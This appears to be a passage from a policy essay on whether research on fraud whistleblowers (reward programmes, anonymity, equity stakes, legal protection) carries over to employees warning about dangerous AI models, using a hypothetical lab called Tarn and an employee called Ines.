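Investigators can usually establish afterwards whether a company committed fraud by examining its invoices and payments, and the studies rely on this. Dyck and colleagues dropped the suits that courts had dismissed, Dey and colleagues counted settlements, and the prosecutors in Hamburg always learned the truth if they investigated. The evidence therefore applies fairly well to Ines's false-statement case, in which Tarn claims to monitor its models and the logs show that it doesn't.

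The strictest rule produced the most accurate reports in the experiment, but that result applies badly to a warning that a model could become dangerous. Suppose a whistleblower correctly estimates that an unreleased model has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. Nine times out of ten there will be no disaster, and she will appear to have been wrong. If the rule required the predicted harm to happen, she would usually be left without protection. Protection would have to depend on whether her evidence was good when she reported it, and judging that takes experts and leaves more room for honest disagreement.

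Forecasts also lose their value quickly. False Claims Act cases typically stay secret for about two years while the government investigates. Astra was released two years after the preview of o1, so an investigation of that length might end after everyone had stopped using the model.

Anonymity protects employees less at an AI lab because so few people may know about a problem. More than a third of the employees who exposed frauds hid their names, but that would do little for Ines if she were one of six people who had seen a test result. Mechtenberg and colleagues discuss a partial solution from a theoretical study by Chassang and Padró i Miquel, in which investigators make their visits depend less on reports. Suppose someone reports Tarn in 10% of quarters and inspectors always visit in response. If they never visit otherwise, a visit proves that one of the six has talked. If they also visit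 in 30% of the quarters without a report, only 10 of their 37 visits over 100 quarters follow a report. Regular outside evaluations could protect staff in the same way, as long as evaluators routinely question many of them.

Employees with equity can lose far more money by speaking out than they could expect from a reward. Daniel Kokotajlo put an estimated $2 million at risk, 14 times the reward that the average whistleblower under the False Claims Act could expect. The average reward would not have persuaded someone who was mainly worried about money. Three whistleblowers in the fraud sample received between $35 million and $70 million, but payments that large depend on recovering huge sums from the company, and fines under the AI laws are small by comparison.

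Owning shares could lead an employee to expose a problem before it destroys the company, or to hide it until she can sell. Dyck and colleagues checked whether employees behaved more like investors at companies where the average worker held more than $6,699 in stock options, the top quarter of their sample, and their results didn't change. Those holdings are far too small to show much about how a researcher with millions at stake would behave. AI researchers may have less reason to worry about finding work, however. Jan Leike joined a rival soon after criticising OpenAI, while 42% of the False Claims Act whistleblowers whose careers were traced were in a different industry about eight years after their lawsuits.

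The biggest gap in this research is that it concerns lawbreaking, while AI companies may be doing nothing illegal. Both American reward programmes pay only when a company has broken the law, and even in the Hamburg game, the instructions mentioned an invented law that forbade the harmful choice. None of this research shows whether people would report more often, or more accurately, if the law protected warnings about dangerous but legal conduct. New York's general whistleblower law already protects some such warnings in every industry. Researchers could compare safety reports there with those in states that protect only reports of violations, which would be more relevant to AI than another study of accounting fraud.
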